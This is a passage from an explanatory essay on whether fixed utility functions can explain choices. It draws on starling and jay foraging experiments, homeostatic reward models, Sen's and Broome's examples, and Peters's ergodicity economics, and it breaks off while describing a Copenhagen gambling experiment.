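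Six birds per group are enough to detect a large and consistent effect, especially when each bird serves as its own comparison, but too few to show that an effect is absent. The experiment with decoys could easily have missed a modest influence. The p-values of 0.06 in one group and 0.677 in the other do not show that the groups differed, because the researchers analysed the groups separately instead of testing the difference directly. The extra feeding also raised both treatments to the higher level of intake, and well-fed birds have less at stake, which may have weakened any response to the decoys. The experiment without decoys provides the strongest evidence. It shows that a change in intake alone can produce a shift that other researchers might have attributed to a decoy.

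The same explanation may apply to a 2001 experiment on grey jays. Jays that had previously chosen between two options of one raisin each were later more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins than jays that had previously chosen between one raisin and three. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the first group had collected about 25 raisins by then and the second about 62, so the bolder jays may have had less food stored. The researchers do not claim that hunger explains every such case. Trimmer (2013) argues in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity* that some violations of regularity need not be mistakes.

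### Reward as the reduction of a need

The table for the stew and the nap simply listed a value for each state of hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for calculating such values. They describe an animal's internal state, H, by variables such as glucose level and body temperature. Each variable hᵢ has a setpoint hᵢ*, its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the animal is from its setpoints:

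D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine the shape of the curve. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Keramati and Gutkin take n > m > 1, which makes a large deficit disproportionately bad. Suppose that n = 4 and m = 2, and that food reserves are the only variable, with a setpoint of 10. The drive is then the square of the distance from 10. A meal that adds 2 units earns the following rewards:

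| Reserves before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The reward falls from 20 to −4, even though the meal and the function are the same in every row. Utility here is fixed over outcomes that include the internal state, which is the second of the four meanings of "fixed".

The formula also fits the starlings' stronger preference for the larger meal when hungry. If we ignore delays, a bird 6 units short of its setpoint gains 27 from a meal of 3 units and 11 from a meal of 1. A bird 4 units short gains 15 and 7. The first bird therefore gives up 16 by choosing the smaller meal, while the second gives up only 8.

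The reward from food also depends on the bird's other needs. Suppose the bird with reserves of 4 is also 6 units short of water. Its drive is now √(6⁴ + 6⁴), about 50.9, and the 2-unit meal lowers it to √(4⁴ + 6⁴), about 39.4. The meal's reward is the difference, 11.5, compared with 20 when the bird was not thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that one need often suppresses the appetite for things that satisfy another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

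Rewards of this kind guide an animal well only if it discounts the future. Each reward is the difference between one drive and the next, so without discounting the intermediate terms cancel and the total depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Suppose its drive starts at 36. It can eat at once and bring the drive to 0, for a reward of 36. Or it can go hungry until the drive is 64 and then eat, for rewards of −28 and 64, which also add up to 36. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the second plan is worth only −28 + 0.9 × 64 = 29.6. In general, for a process that never ends,

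Σ γᵗ rₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

where both sums start at t = 0. The animal can't change D₀, its present drive, so the policy that earns the most discounted reward is also the one that keeps the discounted total of its later drives lowest. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence in continuous time. They offer it as a reason why animals discount future rewards at all.

The model partly answers Van Gelder's complaint that utility theories cannot explain why utilities change. The reward for eating changes because the need for food changes, while the setpoint and the curve stay the same. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines both.

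An animal cannot wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates this from taste and smell, and calculates the reward from that estimate. They use this to explain an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered directly to the stomach. Animals also seek out saccharin, which has no calories. On this account, an animal's learned values can be wrong even though the function that defines reward is fixed.

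### A preference left over from training

A second set of starling experiments is harder to reconcile with a fixed utility for food and hunger. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004) trained twelve birds on two keys that gave identical food. Each bird used one key when it was hungry and the other after it had eaten, and received food equally often from each. When the researchers then offered both keys, the birds preferred the one they had used when hungrier.

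Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005), in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, measured how much delay this preference could outweigh. The key that birds met after eating always delivered food in 10 seconds, while the key they met when hungry took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds. At equal delays, the birds strongly preferred the "hungry" key. The preference weakened as that key's delay grew, and the birds became indifferent only at 17.5 seconds, a 75% longer wait than for the other key.

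Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) report in their review, *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, that the birds' hunger at the time of the choice did not affect how strong the preference was. They call the phenomenon state-dependent valuation learning, and they and others have also found it in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. Effort can produce it too. Starlings that had to make more flights to reach one reward later preferred its signal, even when they no longer had to fly for it.

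Adding present hunger to the outcome doesn't explain this preference. When the delays are equal, both keys give the same food after the same wait to the same bird in the same condition, so any function u(food, delay, present hunger) must assign them the same value. Changing the bird's hunger at the test would change both values equally and leave it indifferent. When the "hungry" key is slower, a function that decreases with delay assigns the other key a higher value.

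Pompilio and Kacelnik found that the birds' preference was not due to misremembering the delays. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, tested the same possibility in a related experiment. In some sessions, birds met keys with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and in others, keys with delays of 10 and 20 seconds. Given a choice between the two 10-second keys, seven birds chose the one that had been the quicker of its pair 69.7 per cent of the time. The researchers also sometimes left a key lit for a minute without delivering food, to see when the birds pecked fastest. They pecked fastest at around 10 seconds for both keys, so they knew that the waits were the same and still preferred one key.

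Expected utility theory can accommodate the preference if we redescribe the outcome to include the key's history, as in "food from the key that fed me when I was hungry". Joyce's rule would require this addition if the bird really prefers food with that history. Gustafsson's stricter rule allows it only if such a preference could be rational. A woman might reasonably stay loyal to a baker who gave her bread during a famine, but it is hard to see what a starling would gain from loyalty to a coloured key.

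The bird's choice doesn't violate the axioms either. A bird that always ranks the "hungry" key above the other has a consistent ranking, so a dealer could not lead it through a series of trades it prefers and back to where it started. Its choice looks like a mistake only if we assume that it is choosing for the sake of food, because a bird that chooses the 15-second key over the 10-second one waits five seconds longer for the same meal. To criticise its choice, we need a claim about what is good for starlings, and expected utility theory does not provide one.

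The drive formula suggests where the mistake comes from. Suppose a bird's reserves are 4 whenever it meets one key and 8 whenever it meets the other, and both keys give 2 units of food. From the table above, the first key gives a reward of 20 each time and the second a reward of 4. If the bird remembers only the average reward for each key, and not how hungry it was, it will prefer the first key at every later test, whether it is hungry or full. If it remembered that each key gives 2 units of food, and calculated the reward from its present reserves, it would be indifferent. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the bird that stores averages treats a value that depended partly on its hunger as if it belonged entirely to the key.

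*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (Van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) offers a different explanation. In its model, the utility of food is approximately m × r, where m is now the animal's motivation, the gap between its desired and current state, and r is the amount of food. The animal keeps an estimate V of r and corrects it after each meal by an amount proportional to m²(r − V). In one simulation, m is 2 for a depleted animal and 0.2 for a nearly satisfied one, so the depleted animal learns a hundred times faster. An animal that meets a food source when nearly full can therefore go on underestimating it for a long time. At the test, the animal's current motivation multiplies both estimates equally, so it cannot change which source the animal prefers. If this explanation is right, enough training with the second key should remove the preference even if the bird only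 ever meets that key when fed, whereas such training would not remove it if the bird stores average rewards.

### Whether the rule is adaptive

A learning rule that misleads a bird in the laboratory can still serve it well in the wild. Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that wild animals usually come across food one item at a time and decide whether to pursue it or keep looking. Choices between two items side by side may be too rare for natural selection to have removed the errors animals make in them. Kacelnik and colleagues think the rule is likely to be adaptive in the wild, where food tends to benefit an animal more when it is hungry or food is scarce.

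In 2012, the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston built a model to show how natural selection could favour such a rule. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, set out the model and then tested it against rivals. An animal has to survive a winter of 500 steps. It has between 0 and 10 units of energy, uses one per step, and dies if it reaches 0. The environment is either good or sparse. It switches with probability 0.02 at each step, and the animal cannot see which state it is in. The animal chooses between a risky food source and a safe one, though half the time only one of them is available. The average amounts of food per step are as follows:

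| | Good environment | Sparse environment |
|---|---|---|
| Risky source | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Safe source | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The animal keeps a value V for each source and picks the source with the higher value. After eating u units with energy reserves of r, it updates the value of the source it used:

V_new = (1 − β) V_old + β u e^(k(r − 5))

Here β is the learning rate, which McNamara, Trimmer and Houston set at 0.02, and k determines how much the animal's reserves affect the value it records. They found that the rule did best with k = −0.2. A unit of food then counts for about 2.2 when reserves are 1 and about 0.37 when they are 10. In this model, an animal does best if it gives extra weight to food it received when hungry, as the starlings seemed to do. Just under 80 per cent of animals that follow the rule survive the winter.

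The computer scientists Halpern and Seeman asked whether something simpler would do better. Their simplest rule is to take the safe source whenever it is available. Another rule has two internal states, one for preferring each source. The animal starts to prefer the risky source after getting 2 units from it, and the safe source after getting nothing from the risky one. An animal that prefers the safe source still uses the risky one when it has no alternative, so it can switch back. They simulated 100,000 winters for each rule and compared the results with those of an imaginary animal that always knows the state of the environment. They also tried a setting in which both sources are usually available. There, the safe source gives 1.1 units on average in either environment, and the risky source averages 1.6 or 0.6, depending on the environment.

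| Rule | Survival, original settings | Survival, second settings |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment | about 91% | about 86% |
| Always safe | almost 91% | about 70% |
| Two states | over 85% | about 74% |
| Values weighted by hunger | just under 80% | about 5% |

In the original model, the safe source supplies more than the animal uses even in sparse times, so the animal has little reason to take risks. The hunger-weighted rule does worse because a long good spell raises the value of the risky source, and the animal keeps choosing it for a while after conditions worsen. In the second setting, that delay is usually fatal. Halpern and Seeman looked for the best k in that setting, but the slow learning rate may be partly responsible, since the environment changes every 50 steps on average.

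These results undermine the claim that the 2012 model explains how the rule evolved. If animals could easily have followed a simpler rule and survived more often, selection should have favoured it. The results do not show that the hunger-weighted rule harms starlings in the wild. Halpern and Seeman acknowledge that this rule can start without knowing which source is safe, whereas the simpler rules require the animal to know in advance. They reply that evolution could supply that knowledge, or that the animal could work it out by keeping track of its last 10 to 15 payoffs.

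They see more promise in the suggestion that animals combine the two kinds of rule, valuing new food sources partly by hunger and then relying on recent results. Kacelnik told them that the starlings' preference is short-lived. Once the birds have experienced both sources in the same state, they start to switch to the more rewarding one. A bird that stores average rewards would do the same as new meals replaced the old averages, and so would Van Swieten and Bogacz's learner as its estimates adjusted.

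McNamara and Houston later worked on a different model of hunger as a source of information, published in *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018). It compared animals that track food conditions by Bayesian updating with animals that respond only to their present energy reserves. Reserves rise when food is plentiful and fall when it is scarce, so they are a rough record of recent conditions. Survival differed by less than 1 per cent between the two over most of the range of conditions tested. Bayesian learning had a strong advantage only when the food supply fluctuated sharply and fairly often. The model makes it plausible that selection would favour using bodily states as information. But its animals use their present hunger to decide how hard to look for food, whereas the starlings' preference between keys depended on their past hunger, not their hunger at the test. The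 model does not explain why a bird should associate a particular key with past hunger.

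## Foragers and guests whose choices depend on the other options

A dinner guest who prefers mangoes to apples takes a mango from a full fruit basket. If only one mango and one apple are left, she takes the apple because she doesn't want to be the guest who took the last mango. The economist Amartya Sen used examples like this in the 1990s to argue that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent until we know what they are trying to do.

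Taken at face value, the guest's choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. She picks the apple when offered a mango and an apple, but picks a mango if the host adds a second, identical one. (This principle is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's similarly named independence axiom, which is about mixing the same third prospect into two gambles.) No utility function over pieces of fruit can fit her choices, because adding a mango doesn't change the utility of the apple or the first mango.

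Hunger could explain the apparent violations that Schuck-Paim and colleagues studied in starlings, but the guest may be equally hungry on both occasions. To fit her choices into the theory, we have to describe what she leaves in the basket as well as what she takes. If she gives a utility of 10 to taking a mango and leaving others, 6 to taking an apple and 3 to taking the last mango, she maximises utility both times.

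In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. If he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would rather stay at home, because the extra offer has taught you something about him that changes what you expect from tea at his house. The dinner guest learns nothing from the number of mangoes; she wants to avoid leaving none for the others. Animals can also learn from the options available, although they don't share the guest's concern for manners.

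### What a forager's time is worth

Behavioural ecologists often assume that a foraging animal is trying to gain as much energy per minute as it can over the long run. While it handles one item, for instance by opening a shell, it can't look for another. Each minute of handling therefore costs what the animal would otherwise have gained in that minute. If g is its long-run average rate of gain, an item with energy e and handling time h is worth

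e − g·h

An animal that meets a single item should take it if this number is above zero, that is, if e/h is greater than g. *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions* compares the problem to deciding whether to hire the candidate in front of you or wait for a better one.

Suppose that item A has 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to handle, while item B has 6 units and takes 4 minutes. B gives more energy per minute of handling, but that doesn't make it the better choice, because the animal has to search again after every item. Say that each search takes the same time and always turns up one A and one B, of which the animal can take only one. Its average gain per minute is then as follows:

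| | Searches take 10 minutes | Searches take 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/13.5 ≈ 0.74 |
| Always take B | 6/14 ≈ 0.43 | 6/7.5 = 0.80 |

In the poorer habitat, the animal's best average rate of gain is g = 0.5 units of energy per minute. A is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B is worth 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, so the animal should take A. In the richer habitat, g = 0.8, A is worth 2 and B is worth 2.8, so it should take B. A provides 4 more units of energy than B but takes 6 more minutes, so it is the better choice only if g is below two-thirds.

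The choice between A and B reverses even though the foods, the animal's hunger and its objective are the same. Suppose the animal spends the whole season in one habitat and can't tell in advance how long its searches will take. The richer habitat also has berries, which each have 1 unit of energy and take 5 minutes to eat. At g = 0.8, a berry is worth 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3, so the animal should never eat one. But it can use berries as a sign of a rich habitat, and take A when it sees none and B when it sees some. An observer who recorded only the options and the choices would say that an irrelevant alternative had reversed the animal's preference.

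How closely real animals follow the formula depends on the kind of choice. According to *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, animals are close to optimal when they decide whether to take an opportunity or pass it up. When they choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, they tend to take the smaller one even where the larger would give a better overall rate. Some animals might therefore choose B in both habitats. The calculation still shows that a sensible forager could reverse its choice, so not every such reversal is irrational.

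### When a food may vanish or return

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that a forager maximising its rate of gain can violate transitivity too. Their model has three foods, each with its own energy content and handling time. Each food also has some probability of disappearing and some probability of coming back, whatever the animal eats. They could work out from these numbers which food the animal should choose from any combination.

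The University of Bristol press release *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* lists the two assumptions behind the result. The options available now must help predict those available soon, and at least one option must take a different amount of time to handle than the others.

A simplified version, with every probability set to 0 or 1, shows how the assumptions combine. A bird has twenty minutes to feed before the tide covers the shore. It may find three foods there:

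| | Energy | Handling time (minutes) | Energy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mussel | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Worms, per helping | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Crab | 22 | 10 | 2.2 |

If the bird doesn't take a mussel or a crab at once, it loses the chance. Worms that are there at the start stay for the whole twenty minutes, and if there are none at the start, none appear later. The bird's best plan depends on which foods it finds:

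| Foods present | Best plan | Energy | Next best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mussel and worms | Worms four times | 36 | Mussel: 30 |
| Worms and crab | Crab, then worms twice | 40 | Worms four times: 36 |
| Mussel and crab | Mussel | 30 | Crab, then nothing: 22 |
| All three | Crab, then worms twice | 40 | Worms four times: 36 |

In the first three rows, the bird chooses worms over the mussel, the crab over worms, and the mussel over the crab, so its choices form a cycle. Its choices in the last two rows violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The bird takes the mussel when the only other option is the crab, but takes the crab when worms are also present.

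A single transitive ranking of plans produces all four choices. From best to worst, the bird's ranking is the crab followed by worms, worms four times, the mussel, and the crab followed by nothing. Taking the crab begins the best plan if there are worms on the shore and the worst if there are none. A dealer could not exploit the bird as he could the trader with cyclic preferences, because when all three foods are available the bird takes the crab and would not swap it.

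McNamara and his co-authors also found that violations can occur when a missing food is likely to come back. If a rich food is gone but will probably be back in a few minutes, a quick snack can be better than a long meal because it leaves the animal free to eat the rich food when it reappears. The press release compares this to a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. Houses take different lengths of time to renovate, so whether he should buy house A or house B can depend on house C.

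These effects disappear if the options available now don't predict those available later. Suppose that after ten minutes the shore has worms with probability one half, whether or not it had any at the start. The crab is then worth 22 + 0.5 × 18 = 31 units on average, compared with 30 for the mussel, so the bird should prefer the crab whether or not it can see worms now. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, use the term autocorrelation for the tendency of conditions to resemble those nearby in time or place. They point out that without it, the presence of one option would not change the value of another.

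In earlier models, similar results came from the animal's need for insurance. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an option the animal doesn't choose can protect it against a later run of bad luck. Trimmer used this idea to explain violations of regularity. In his model, an animal with middling energy reserves should choose B when it has only A and B, but A when C is also available. A is the cautious option, and the animal can safely stay with it for longer when C is available, because C supplies more food than B and the animal can switch to it if its reserves run low. This explanation depends on reserves that rise and fall, whereas the animal in the 2014 model simply maximises its rate of gain.

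### What the forager's inconsistency proves

Some animals do make intransitive choices. Grey jays collecting food to store preferred one raisin 28 cm into a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred one at 28 cm to three at 56 cm. The 2014 model may not explain these choices. McNamara and colleagues said they used the rate of energy gain because it was a plausible and simple quantity for showing the logic, and they did not claim that real animals always maximise it.

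The model also doesn't match most experiments on the effect of extra options, in which the options on one trial don't predict those on the next. A perfectly informed animal in these experiments would have no reason to let a third option sway it. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals may respond as if the options did predict one another, because in the wild they often do. If so, their bad choices in the experiment are what Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, call a side effect of a rule that does well overall. Calling the jays' choices a side effect is a different defence from calling them optimal, because it doesn't make them the right choices in the experiment.

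Researchers could tell the two apart by controlling how long the options last. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty suggests training animals on foods that differ in how likely they are to disappear and return. If the animals are tracking these probabilities, their violations should grow or shrink as the probabilities change. Fawcett and colleagues also expect many such biases to be stronger in species that live on short-lived, clumped food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers whose food is always available.

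The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the 2014 result was unsurprising, because the animal has more than three options once we count those that may appear and disappear. A forum post, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, explains this with conditional preferences. Someone who prefers A to B when she expects more B later need not prefer A to B in all circumstances. Fawcett and colleagues add that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, including a choice between decision rules that each specify what to do in every situation. But an animal's observed choices are steps in a long sequence.

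Gintis is right about the logic, but the result still counts against a common test of rationality, which records which item an animal takes and checks whether the items fall into a consistent order. The shore bird fails this test, and it would get less energy if it passed, because no fixed order of the three foods gets the most energy in every row of the table. Suppose that it always preferred the crab to worms and worms to the mussel. When it found only a mussel and a crab, it would take the crab and get 22 units instead of 30. If it moved the mussel above the crab and kept worms above the mussel, it would have to take worms over the crab and get 36 units instead of 40.

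The critics of fixed utilities are right that an agent that gave each food one number and always took the item with the highest would be too rigid for a shore where foods come and go. But the successful bird still maximises one quantity, its energy over the twenty minutes, as the defenders say. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) makes a similar point by separating what an animal chooses (a crab) from what it has preferences about (the crab followed by worms, or by nothing). On this view, the animal's choices that seem irrational are ordinary adjustments to the state of the world.

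### Could any behaviour pass?

In both the mango and the crab examples, we restored consistency by making the outcomes more detailed. The main objection to this defence is that it can be used for anything. Let S be a set of options and c(S) whatever an agent picks from it. If we treat "x, picked from S" as an outcome, we can define

u(x, S) = 1 if x = c(S), and 0 otherwise.

The agent now maximises utility whatever it does. Even if it chose by tossing a coin, we could write down its choices and construct a utility function to fit them. With ten options, there are 5,110 such outcomes (one for each option in each set of two or more) instead of ten. The function restates the list of choices, so we can't use it to criticise any of them or to predict what the agent will choose from a set of options it hasn't met.

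The philosopher John Broome replied to this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home instead. His preferences are circular if staying at home is a single outcome, but not if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's rule, which Gustafsson used against the cyclic trader, is that we should count these as two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If Maurice has no good reason to care which trip he turned down, he ought to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and we have to count them as one outcome.

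The guest passes this test easily. Taking the last mango deprives someone else of it and may look greedy, and it is reasonable to care about either. She can never choose between the last mango and one of many, because no basket offers both. But she prefers one of many mangoes to an apple, and an apple to the last mango, so we can infer that she prefers one of many to the last, provided that an apple counts as the same outcome each time. We could not infer this if we also treated apples as different outcomes depending on what else was in the basket. Broome's rule forbids that unless she has a reason to care about the difference.

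A man might instead take a mango over an apple if the basket holds an even number of grapes, and an apple if the number is odd. He doesn't eat the grapes, and nobody else cares how many there are. Broome's rule forbids treating "a mango beside an odd number of grapes" as a separate outcome that he likes less, because there is no good reason to prefer a mango beside eight grapes to the same mango beside nine. That leaves only two outcomes, a mango and an apple, and he ranks them both ways, so his choices are irrational under the theory.

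To reach that verdict, we had to decide which preferences are reasonable, but many people liked expected utility theory because it seemed to leave that to the agent. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that rationality can require our preferences to fit together but can't tell us what to prefer. Joyce's rule for describing outcomes suits them better, because it depends only on whether the agent does prefer one description to the other, but it would not rule out the choices of the man with the grapes. Broome accepts that we have to judge which preferences are reasonable, and argues that the Humeans can't avoid doing so either. If no preference is unreasonable in itself, any set of choices can be made to fit together, so requiring them to fit together rules nothing out.

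Broome's argument seems right, but his rule is hard to apply to tastes. Nobody asks the guest for a reason to like mangoes more than apples, so it is not obvious why the man should need one for disliking odd numbers. If odd numbers make him uneasy, the unease is a reason, and eating a mango uneasily is a worse outcome than eating one in peace. But then we would expect other signs of unease, such as asking for a grape to be removed or avoiding a table laid for seven. Without such signs, the only evidence that he cares about the number of grapes is the behaviour that his caring was supposed to explain.

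We can look for this sort of evidence without deciding what is reasonable, and it distinguishes the guest from the man with the grapes. If she is being polite, she should take the last mango once the host brings in another basketful, and perhaps also when she is the only guest. If she still refuses it when nobody else wants one, we were wrong about her reasons. This test can't replace Broome's rule, because a man who was uneasy about odd numbers everywhere would pass it, and we might still think his preference foolish.

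The forager's choices are the easiest to reconcile with maximising expected utility. A crab followed by worms gives the bird more food than a crab followed by nothing, and food was what the bird was trying to maximise before we redescribed its options. For the guest, we had to add consideration for others to the pleasure of eating. For the man with the grapes, we would have to add something for which his choices are the only evidence.

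Biologists face a version of the emptiness objection. When an animal departs from a model's predictions, biologists can nearly always imagine a richer environment in which its behaviour would be best. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends revising models in this way, treating failed predictions as a way to improve them. Fawcett and colleagues warn that finding one adaptive explanation doesn't rule out others, and ask that each model also predict when a bias should be stronger or weaker. The 2014 model can make such predictions because, before the animal chooses, researchers can measure energy, handling times and the probability that a food will return.

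## A gambler whose wealth compounds

The value of a bet can depend on the bets that follow it, just as the crab's value to the shore bird depended on what the bird could eat next. The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists have neglected this. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he uses the example of a coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails.

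Suppose she starts with £100 and stakes everything in every round. A round multiplies her wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 on average, so her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail, in either order, take her from £100 to £90, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is a fall of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). Heads and tails come up about equally often over a long game, so her wealth will typically shrink at this rate.

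| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £163 | £59 | 38% |
| 50 | £1,147 | £7.18 | 24% |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 | 14% |

A few very lucky games account for the high averages. After 100 rounds, more than half of the average comes from games with at least 71 heads. Such a game turns £100 into at least £117 million, but only about one game in 62,000 goes this well.

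### The long-run argument

One traditional defence of maximising expected utility is that it gives good results in the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, for an expected profit of 10p. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads in a long series of independent tosses will very probably be close to one half. In 1,000 tosses, it has a 99.9% chance of falling between 45% and 55%. Someone who buys the bet 1,000 times is therefore almost certain to make between £50 and £150. The argument also applies to a series of different decisions, provided they are independent and none involves very extreme probabilities or utilities.

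The argument fails when each stake depends on earlier results. In the textbook's example, each startup has a 20% chance of returning ten times the investment and otherwise loses it all. An investor receives £100,000 every year for ten years and puts each year's money into a new startup. She has an 89% chance of ending with at least the £1 million she would have had by saving the money, because one success is enough. But if she receives £100,000 only once and reinvests everything each year, she loses everything unless all ten startups succeed. The chance of that is about one in ten million, although her expected wealth is over £100 million.

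The law of large numbers applies to quantities that add up from round to round, and when wealth compounds, the quantity that adds up is its logarithm. In Peters's game, a head adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to the logarithm of the gambler's wealth and a tail subtracts 0.511, for an average loss of about 0.053 a round. Over a long enough game, she is almost certain to lose nearly everything. So the long-run argument supports maximising expected money when the stakes are fixed sums, but maximising the expected logarithm of money when the stakes are fixed fractions of wealth. It cannot justify maximising the expected value of whatever utility function an agent has, so defenders of that rule have to rely on the axioms.

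### Peters's proposal

Peters calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. The gambler's wealth is not ergodic, since its expected value rises while her actual wealth almost certainly shrinks. He objects that an expected value averages over all the ways the coin could fall, as if she could pool her winnings with copies of herself in parallel universes. She lives through only one sequence of tosses, so he thinks she should maximise the rate at which her wealth grows over time.

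How to measure growth depends on how wealth changes. To compare a job that pays $12,000 a year with one that pays $2,000 a month, we look at dollars per unit of time. To compare savings accounts, we look at percentage growth, which amounts to the change in the logarithm of wealth per unit of time. Peters writes the general growth rate as

g = Δv(x)/Δt

where x is wealth and Δt is the time that passes. If gains and losses add to wealth, v(x) = x. If they multiply it, v(x) = ln x. An agent who maximises the expected value of g behaves as if v were her utility function. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend this correspondence to other ways in which wealth can grow.

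On this view, which its supporters call ergodicity economics, an agent's circumstances rather than her psychology determine the right utility function. Someone who takes bold risks when the stakes are fixed sums, but is cautious when they are fixed fractions of her wealth, may have the same aim in both cases. Peters acknowledges that gamblers have long known the rule for compounding bets as the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification.

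### What a fixed utility function can do

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied to Peters in the same journal with *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. In the supplement, they point out that expected utility theory ranks probability distributions and can apply to a single choice by one person. The theory does not require anyone to receive the average. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not involve averages over time or people.

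Expected utility also never meant expected money. Bernoulli's own utility function was logarithmic, and Peters himself notes that an agent with this function refuses the coin toss. Bernoulli thought a square root function would work too, and it narrowly rejects the toss. With £100, the gambler has a utility of 10 if she refuses and an expected utility of 9.997 if she plays.

If she has logarithmic utility and can choose how much to bet, she will bet a quarter of her wealth each round. A head then raises her wealth by 12.5% and a tail lowers it by 10%, so it typically grows by a factor of √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006 a round. Her median wealth after 100 rounds is £186, compared with 52p if she bets everything each round.

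The same function can make her refuse a bet when she is poor and accept it when she is rich. Suppose that heads wins her £50 and tails loses her £40:

| Wealth | After heads | After tails | Sum with the same expected log utility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £150 | £60 | £94.87 | Refuse |
| £1,000 | £1,050 | £960 | £1,003.99 | Accept |

She switches at £200. Her wealth is part of her internal state, as hunger was for the starlings, and her choices change with it even though her utility function stays the same.

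This does not cover everything Peters recommends. At a wealth of £100, the bet in percentages and the bet in pounds have the same immediate results, £150 or £60, so a gambler with logarithmic utility for her wealth after the toss refuses both. Peters's growth maximiser also refuses the percentage bet, but she accepts the bet in pounds if she can repeat it indefinitely, because she then gains an average of £5 a round over time. (She must be able to borrow, since three losses at the start would leave her £20 in debt.) Collins, in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, observes that maximisers of growth and of logarithmic utility look alike when bets compound, so telling them apart requires additive bets, such as the one in pounds.

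No utility function over wealth after a single toss is consistent with accepting one of these bets and refusing the other. But we can redescribe the outcomes to include the bets still to come. Having £150 that she must stake again in full differs from having £150 of which she will risk only £40. This redescription easily passes Broome's test, because it is reasonable for her to care what happens to her money next.

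Sometimes a fixed utility function works only if the outcome includes time as well as money. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) considers gambles in which the date of a payment is uncertain, and finds that no utility function of wealth alone reproduces growth-rate maximisation. Suppose one job pays £100 after two days, and another pays £100 after either one day or three, with equal chance. Someone who repeats either job earns £50 a day in the long run. Yet the second job's expected daily rate is the average of £100 and £33.33, or £66.67, which wrongly makes it look better. The foragers' formula avoids this mistake. If each day costs £50 in lost earnings, both jobs are worth 100 − 50 × 2 = 0 on average, so she should be indifferent between them.

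### An experiment with two kinds of gamble

Peters predicts that the same person will seem to have one utility function when gains add and another when they multiply. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this in Copenhagen with 18 people. They had recruited 20, but one fell asleep and another failed to learn the task.

Each participant came in on two days and received 1,000 kroner, about $155, at the start of each. For about an hour they watched nine images change their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other each image multiplied their wealth by a factor between roughly a half and two. The researchers varied which day came first and did not tell participants that the days differed.

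The participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles. Each gamble offered an equal chance of two images, one good and one bad. Participants did not see the results as they played. At the end of each day, the researchers picked ten of each participant's chosen gambles at random and applied the results to that participant's wealth.

To estimate the participants' attitudes to risk, Meder and colleagues fitted the utility function

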